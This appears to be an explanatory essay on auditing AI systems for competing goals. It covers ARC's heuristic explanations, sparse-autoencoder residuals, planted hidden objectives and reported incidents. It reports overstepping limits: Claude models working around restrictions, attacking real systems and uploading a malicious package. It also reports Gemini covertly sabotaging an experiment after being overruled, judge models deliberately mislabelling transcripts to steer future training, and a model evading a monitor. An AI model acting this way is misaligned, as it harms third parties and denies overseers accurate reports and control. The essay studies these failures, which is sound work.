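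| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOTs in the two halves also match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row.

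An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both inputs are TRUE, while an OR gate needs just one. For random inputs, an OR gate therefore outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Each TRUE carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, so all 256 carry 106.25 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit.

The next explanation pairs each connection in one half with its counterpart in the other. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, so the two signals are always opposite and have a correlation of −1. In the seven later pairs, including the one that enters the final gate, either both connections have a NOT or neither does. Stating this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The explanation doesn't yet include any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so they count as random. On average, each layer of random gates halves the correlation, leaving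 −0.125 at the final OR. The chance that both inputs to that gate are FALSE falls from 25% to 21.875%, and the surprise falls to 91.17 bits.

The last explanation adds that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs. Since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the second half always outputs the opposite of the first. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

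The third row's total is only 0.08 bits lower than the second's. Noticing the pattern of ANDs and ORs before the pattern of NOTs would have raised the total to about 114 bits, because the AND/OR pattern has no effect on the estimate without the NOT pattern. A program that adds one regularity at a time, and keeps only those that clearly lower the total, could therefore stop at 107 bits and treat the rest as chance.

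In this case we know there is no better explanation to find, because ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random, copying it with everything reversed and joining the halves with an OR. That construction fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random, which matches the 23 bits of the explanation. ARC suggests that, in general, there is no reason to expect a better explanation if the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing a behaviour. Applying this test to a trained network would first require measuring how much selection the training involved.

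### Explaining a given network

Minimum message length and the closely related *minimum description length* are methods for choosing a model for a set of data. Applied to the 256 outputs, they would yield "always TRUE", which takes very few bits. Surprise accounting is instead used to explain why a particular circuit's gates produce those outputs.

The difference matters when some inputs are untested. Suppose an auditor has tried 250 of the 256 combinations and seen only TRUE. "Always TRUE" is the shortest description of these results even if the circuit outputs FALSE for one of the other six. The 23-bit explanation rules out a FALSE output because it follows from the gates and covers every input. Similarly, "helpful in all 10,000 requests" describes an assistant's record, but an explanation of how the network produces helpful answers could also show when it would stop producing them.

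If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation of its answers, even though it is inelegant. By ARC's measure, the table is a poor explanation only if another explanation has a lower total surprise.

### The choice of reference class

The number of bits in the circuit example depends on the *reference class*, the set of circuits from which we imagine this one was drawn. ARC assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, so specifying the final gate took one bit. It would have taken four bits if all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely. If the explanation must also specify which of the 15 gates it is about, that adds 3.9 bits. At the other extreme, the reference class could include only circuits whose second half reverses the first and whose final gate is an OR. These circuits all output TRUE on every input,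 so the total surprise would be zero and there would seem to be nothing to explain.

Choosing the reference class after studying the circuit is like designing a programming language after seeing the deviations. Small changes to the class would leave the 23-bit explanation in first place, since it is 84 bits better than its nearest rival, but they could easily reverse the order of the two explanations at about 107 bits. ARC knew how the circuit had been made, but there is no agreed reference class for trained networks. ARC wants to allow several classes for the same network, including subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact distribution, and acknowledges that much of its surprise accounting remains informal.

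### Good results for the wrong reason

One intended use is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, flagging an output that the network produced for a different reason than usual. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Someone judging by the video would not have recorded a deviation.

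The auditor would first explain why a system's outputs look good on trusted examples, then check whether that explanation also accounts for each new output. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed this check as a possible warning of a treacherous turn, in which a system that has behaved well begins to act against the people who run it.

The method would also flag harmless behavior the first time it appears, such as when an assistant solves a problem in a new but legitimate way. And it would miss a bad mechanism already at work in the trusted examples. If the robot arm had been fooling the camera from the start, the method wouldn't flag it, because that would be the arm's usual way of getting a good result.

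These are problems with the idea, and there is no working version to test. According to a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put this work on hold while it tries to explain why models perform well at all.

### Rare outputs without sampling

The second use is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC points out that estimating this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

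The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one cause produced them all, the probability of all three could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A competing goal could be such a cause, because it would coordinate otherwise unrelated actions. ARC answers that any such correlation has an explanation, which someone can find and give to the estimator.

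ARC requires its estimators to be *mechanistic*, a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, an estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that assuming independence gives a predicted average output of 0, but a network outputs 1 for all 100 inputs that someone has checked. An ordinary sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, until given an explanation of why the network outputs 1. ARC wants estimates that never depend on trusting observed behaviour because a capable system may recognise a test and behave well only there, though the rule looks perverse for a random sample.

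In 2025 ARC set itself a standard for such estimators, the *matching sampling principle*. ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, provided that the estimator receives an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights. The estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. ARC hopes that a method matching sampling in the worst case will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

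### Results up to 2026

The clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before. The paper estimates the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through them.

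The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of activity in each successive layer. It describes each distribution by its averages, variances, covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times better than sampling, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse.

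The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, the error was under 30%. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event, and on average its estimates would be worse than guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

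The method works because random weights produce distributions close to a bell curve. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures from that curve much more important, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this advice with each training step. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

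Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and acknowledged that its methods break down as the number of layers grows and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, covers networks with 32 layers. A method that tracked only averages and variances through the layers had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The best published entries used sampling or carefully chosen sets of inputs, and some teams reduced their errors by combining sampling with calculations from the weights. The leading teams published nothing, so the survey can't show whether a purely mechanistic method can win.

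The evidence for language models comes from the small networks that Wu and Hilton studied. Their estimates from internal activations were not the most accurate, but methods using the models' internals still beat naive sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. Nobody has yet used a heuristic explanation to find a competing goal in a deployed model.

### Criticism and reply

ARC's programme rests on the belief that every surprising mathematical fact, even one that no one can prove, has a reasonably short explanation. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts this. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which is about grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

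The critic's main objection concerns facts that a network has simply learned from its data. If a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in history and not in the network, so a heuristic explanation has to include the link as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, the explanation might also include "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to", which would leave no reason to look for a hidden goal. Deciding which brute facts to allow is much like deciding which part of a residual to call noise.

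A second objection is that a program searching for explanations could waste compute. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. A search that rewards better explanations might use all its compute rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety.

Explanations of what AI systems do will probably need to mention competence and goals, just as we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. But suppose a system guards a diamond, and we explain the image on the security camera by saying that the system is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond. This explanation holds equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera, so a goal attribution can be accurate and still not help an auditor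 tell which it did.

ARC replied in 2026 by distinguishing more sharply between computation and data. It now holds that everything a network computes should have an explanation, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the data can go unexplained, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now aims for a single explanation of the whole network and no longer plans to divide its effort between particular behaviours.

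This is a good answer in principle to the worry about brute facts. It also makes the task larger, as ARC accepts. In its 2026 overview, ARC concedes that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's leaders put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI arrives at about 10%, while the critic puts it near zero.

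Even a complete copy of a network's weights may not reveal a hidden trigger. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network could be scrambled in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it, so its method would have to be in place from the start of training.

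### The part of a network's activity that features miss

Attempts to explain a model's internal activity in human-readable terms also leave a residual. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild the activity at some layer from a few *features*, each a direction in the activity that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the difference is called the *reconstruction error*. This error would be easier to deal with if it were random noise.

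Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this by replacing the activity in a small language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula applied to the original activity predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text.

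The reconstruction error is therefore a structured residual. The autoencoder is a fixed calculation, so anyone who knows the original activity can compute the error exactly. The finding is that a very simple formula already captures much of it. This need not mean that the autoencoder missed any features. If it rebuilt every activity pattern at 90% of its proper strength, a linear formula would predict the error perfectly, although no feature was missing. Engels and colleagues found that the other half of the error contained fewer undiscovered features, but still caused a proportionate share of the damage when they inserted the rebuilt activity into the model.

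This error remains in later work. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, maps how features in a language model influence one another and the model's answer. The maps include "error nodes" for the activity that the features don't capture. A researcher can see what an error node affects but not what produced it. If a competing goal acted mainly through this activity, the map would show its effects but not their source.

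A practical test of such tools is whether they help anyone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from language models and edited the prompts to find what caused them. They then asked AI agents to predict the results, and agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. For now, an auditor who wants to know what else would trigger a deviation will probably learn more by editing the prompt and running it again than by using these tools.

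## Planted goals and reported incidents

An auditor may report a competing goal that a model doesn't have, or miss one that it does. To find out how often a method makes each mistake, researchers must test it on models whose goals they already know. Suppose a method detects 90% of competing goals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models without one. If one model in 100 has a competing goal, only about 15% of the method's alarms will be correct. Measuring these error rates precisely takes many known cases. If a method finds the goal in ten models out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

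### One objective behind many oddities

Researchers can create a case where the goal is known by training that goal into a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden objective was to do whatever *reward models* score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and its scores can be wrong. The researchers made up about fifty scoring errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors, but held some back.

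A user of this model would have seen chocolate in an unsuitable recipe one day and an odd naming style in code the next. These deviations share no topic, wording or type of user, so a search for a common feature would probably fail. Their only connection is what the model had learned about reward models. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded, which is good evidence that it had learned an aim as well as a list of habits.

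Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective. That single failure could have been due to bad luck rather than limited access, but access clearly helped the other teams, because the training data described the errors in plain English.

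### How far planted goals resemble unplanned ones

A goal that a model acquired by accident would have no such description. It might result from thousands of small rewards, none of them suspicious on its own. Researchers also tend to plant goals they can state in a sentence, and to add them in a short burst of extra training, which may make them easier to separate from everything else the model has learned. Success with planted goals therefore probably overstates how well a method would find an unplanned one. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a planted goal is unlikely to do better on an unplanned one.

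Researchers who plant a goal know for certain only how they trained the model and, as Smith and colleagues point out, still have to work out what it believes and wants. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, so that a second copy could decide each case from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have learned a habit of writing more critically about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could settle it. It is similarly unclear what models believe and want when they have been trained to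 misbehave on a trigger, a pattern that ordinary testing misses.

### What a list of incidents can show

Reported incidents avoid this problem, because nobody planted the behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from the company's Claude models, in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
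- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It discovered them in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours are forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

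This looks like a structured residual because, if the attributed goal is to do the task within its limits, the deviations cluster where a limit blocks the task. But the way the cases were selected could produce the same pattern. When Claude meets a restriction and stops, there is no incident to find. Three of the four categories are also defined by a limit that Claude crossed, so a search for such cases will find them even if Claude respects almost all of its limits.

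We can't tell how often Claude works around restrictions without knowing how many times it met one, including the times it stopped. Twenty workarounds would show a strong tendency if it met 25 restrictions, but would be rare lapses if it met 100,000. We also need to know how common restrictions are across all tasks. Suppose 16 of 20 unintended actions involved a restriction. If 80% of all tasks do too, the presence of a restriction doesn't help predict unintended actions. If only 1% of tasks do, unintended actions are about 400 times as frequent in those tasks as in the rest.

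The best-known case doesn't obviously fit the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had no obvious restriction to work around, and more likely failed to distinguish an example task from a real one.

An earlier investigation shows how hard it is to find a useful denominator for an incident rate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security exercises, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the search had missed. In September Anthropic reported a scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which a first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents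 is only weak evidence that the scan catches most incidents, since a scan that catches half would still find all four one time in 16. The incidents comprised seven runs, but seven in 481 million is not a useful rate, because many of the transcripts had nothing to do with security and may never have given Claude a similar opportunity.

A fixed set of runs is more informative. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of an exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 35%. The rate applies to an exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. It may be somewhat high, because people write incident reports about tests that went wrong.

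### Rates from constructed scenarios

Researchers who build a situation know exactly how often a model faced it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for simulated workplaces in which AI agents behaved badly, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. Another language model sorted the transcripts by outcome.

In one scenario, an agent works at a fictional AI laboratory that plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The project leader has overruled the agent's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, hiding the interference in 11 and telling the team in the other eight. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and only once, but every model interfered openly at least twice. Gemini's methods varied between runs and included changing the settings, replacing the experiment's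 inputs and rewriting its code. All of them would have stopped the experiment from working as the team intended, so the outcome was more consistent than the actions.

These rates have denominators, but selection affects them too. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of 11 in 20 therefore comes from a scenario chosen partly because Gemini misbehaved in it. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, since another model's low rate may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

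Gemini may also have recognised the test, since in 12 of the 20 runs it wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to support any conclusion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a scenario in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, but said it is unclear what findings from such research can prove about ordinary use, because researchers construct the situations deliberately.

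### Tests that separate a goal from a mistake

We would expect different behavior when the situation changes depending on whether the cause is a competing goal, a false belief or a gap in ability. Suppose the assistant in World B gives bad tax advice that benefits a particular product.

| Change to the situation | Competing goal | False belief | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual method, but leave another way to promote the product | The deviations take a new form | No reason to use the other way | No reason to use the other way |
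| Make the bad advice useless to the product | The deviations stop | They continue | They continue |
| Supply the correct fact | They continue | They stop | They continue |
| Supply a tool that does the difficult step | They continue | They continue | They stop |
| Ask about something new that affects the product's sales | Deviations appear there | Only if the same belief matters | Only if the same skill is needed |

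No single row is conclusive. A system with a competing goal may not believe the auditor's claim that the product no longer benefits. A habit can also persist after it stops being useful. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit becomes the better explanation.

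Lynch and colleagues ran the second test in the table with unusually good controls. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, they also told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In a reversed version, developers would use those labelled "compliant". A third version mentioned no consequence.

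Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 calls under the standard version, 28% with no stated consequence and 17% with the consequence reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3% when the consequence was reversed. The 90 calls covered 18 transcripts, about five calls each, so the results are not fully independent, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. Misreading the transcripts alone can't explain these differences, because the transcripts and the correct label never changed.

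Some of the wrong labels seem to come from a mistake. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, some judges reasoned that a model that refuses a harmful instruction is complying with a higher rule. Lynch and colleagues ruled out this reading with a stricter definition of compliance. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels then fell to 7% under the standard version, but in 76% of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to. Refusing is an honest way to object, but it also keeps the transcript out of the negative examples, so it serves the same end as mislabelling.

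Another experiment used the original definition and gave the judges an explicit option to decline. They usually declined, but under the standard version Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 27% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 17%. Those rates dropped to 3% or less when the consequence was reversed. The same pattern appeared when the AI agent that conducts such audits had to label its own results.

This is about as close as published experiments come to showing that deviations serve a goal, in this case protecting behaviour that the judge approves of. A simpler explanation is that a model might avoid whichever label the prompt associates with punishment, regardless of what future models would learn. The deviations would then also reverse when the consequence does. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels in only 1% to 14% of calls under the standard version, so the wording doesn't have this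 effect on every model, but Claude could be more sensitive to it. Testing Claude on transcripts of refusals it has no reason to defend, such as refusals out of laziness, would distinguish the two explanations. The judges' written reasoning supports the goal explanation, because several acknowledged the refusal and then argued that the truthful label would teach future models the wrong lesson.

The difference between companies is weak evidence about which models are safer, because the researchers had selected refusals that reflect Claude's values and didn't search as hard for subjects that might affect other models in the same way.

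### Testing for false beliefs

An auditor has to know what the system believes before supplying the correct fact. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to read this from a model's internal activations. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, could see a whole grid and had to move one square at a time to reach a goal square. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs and collected the key in only 17%, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

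These deviations have a direction, as we would expect from a competing goal. However, up to half of all possible moves would bring the agent closer to the key anyway, so 75% is less striking than it sounds. The 75% may also depend on very few runs. The agent's accuracy averaged 97.2% with a standard deviation of 11 points, which suggests that a few bad runs contain most of the errors. In another test, the agent had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it collected the key in 67% of runs. If it had no preference between the routes, the figure would be about 50%, give or take 5 points.

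The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode its instructions. That could mean a habit, a mistaken belief that the key was needed, or a weak goal of collecting keys. Telling the model that the key is useless would test for the mistaken belief. Placing other objects that games reward, such as coins, would show how far the tendency extends.

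To study the model's beliefs more directly, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small network that reconstructs the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

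The conclusion is plausible, but the percentage probably overstates the evidence for it. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, compared with about 87% on the real one, so the reconstruction made more good moves look wrong than wrong moves look right. Some wrong moves will look optimal by chance on any inaccurate map, and an auditor would need to know how many would look optimal on an equally inaccurate but unrelated one. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal square, but this also lets more moves count as optimal. When they edited the activations at a single layer, the agent's choices didn't change, so it remains unproven that the decoded beliefs cause the moves.

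An agent may also have the right belief and the right preference and still fail to act on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure this with the same model. They divide the value that an action is expected to lose into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the true state

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the exit is on the left and a 30% chance that it is on the right. Finding the exit is worth 1, so going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3. An agent that knew where the exit was could expect 1. If the agent goes right, its expected loss is 0.7. Of this, 0.4 is the belief–action gap, which is how much better going left would have been given the agent's own beliefs. The other 0.3 comes from not knowing where the exit is.

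Across 3,194 decisions, the average belief–action gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore brought the model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs became vaguer. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Lack of information can't explain these moves, and it is hard to imagine a goal they would serve.

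But the gap also depends on the agent's preferences, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from its actions with the Boltzmann formula. After the agent reasoned, the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new actions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. If the inferred preferences are wrong, an agent that acts on its true preferences will appear to have a gap. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't identify the cause of each failure.

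### Rerunning an incident with different evidence

An auditor can test for a false belief without reading activations, by changing the evidence and watching what the model does. For three of the four incidents in its September assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents largely as a false belief, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated.

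Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false belief that the internet was not real is therefore at best part of the explanation for its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Unlike Mythos 5, it went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

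The third model, an internal one used for research, stopped its attack in the original run as soon as it realised that the systems were real. In most of the reruns, it continued. The original transcript looked like a false belief being corrected, and nobody could have known from it alone that the outcome was unusually good.

Mythos 5 may have formed its belief because of its task. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding transcript, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. This makes the distinction between a false belief and a goal less clear than in the table, because the wish to finish a task can produce a belief that makes finishing it seem harmless.

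Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercises. The attribution "solves the exercise" predicts the attacks well, while "solves the exercise within reasonable limits" leaves them unexplained. The same may be true of the October cases of persistence. In both, the simplest way to explain the structure is to remove from the attributed goal the limits that the model doesn't reliably respect, without adding a second goal. The attacks are no less serious for the people whose systems Claude attacked, but this explanation changes what a developer should expect. A model that pursues its task too far is most dangerous when the task is blocked, whereas a model with a separate goal could also cause harm when the task is going well.

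Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, the test can't show whether they would have avoided harmful actions in a real environment.

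### The shortage of labelled examples

Deception shows most clearly why beliefs and goals have to be inferred together. If an assistant makes a false statement, it may be lying, or it may believe what it says. An observer who knew its beliefs could tell which, and one who knew it was trying to be honest could infer its beliefs, but observers usually know neither. Smith and colleagues argue that this is why researchers lack transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and without such transcripts nobody can measure how well a deception detector works.

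Researchers often obtain deceptive transcripts by placing a model in a fictional situation that encourages deception, so the model may be playing a part without intending to mislead anyone. This could be true of the Gemini transcripts, even though Gemini admitted under direct questioning that it had hidden its actions. The researchers supplied much of the motive by including a message history in which Gemini had already objected to the experiment.

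Prompts can also change what a model believes. If a model makes opposite statements in different contexts, both may be honest. Researchers can avoid the question of motive by detecting lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues recommend testing closely related versions of a situation, as Lynch and colleagues did with the labels. This can show what a model responds to, but each label then needs its own investigation. Labelling from the model's written reasoning takes less work, and Smith and colleagues considered that reasoning sound for the models of 2025, though perhaps not for later ones. The September assessment is a reason for more caution. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It also found that new monitors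 that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning would have led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anyone who labelled that transcript from its reasoning alone would have classified the incident as an honest mistake.
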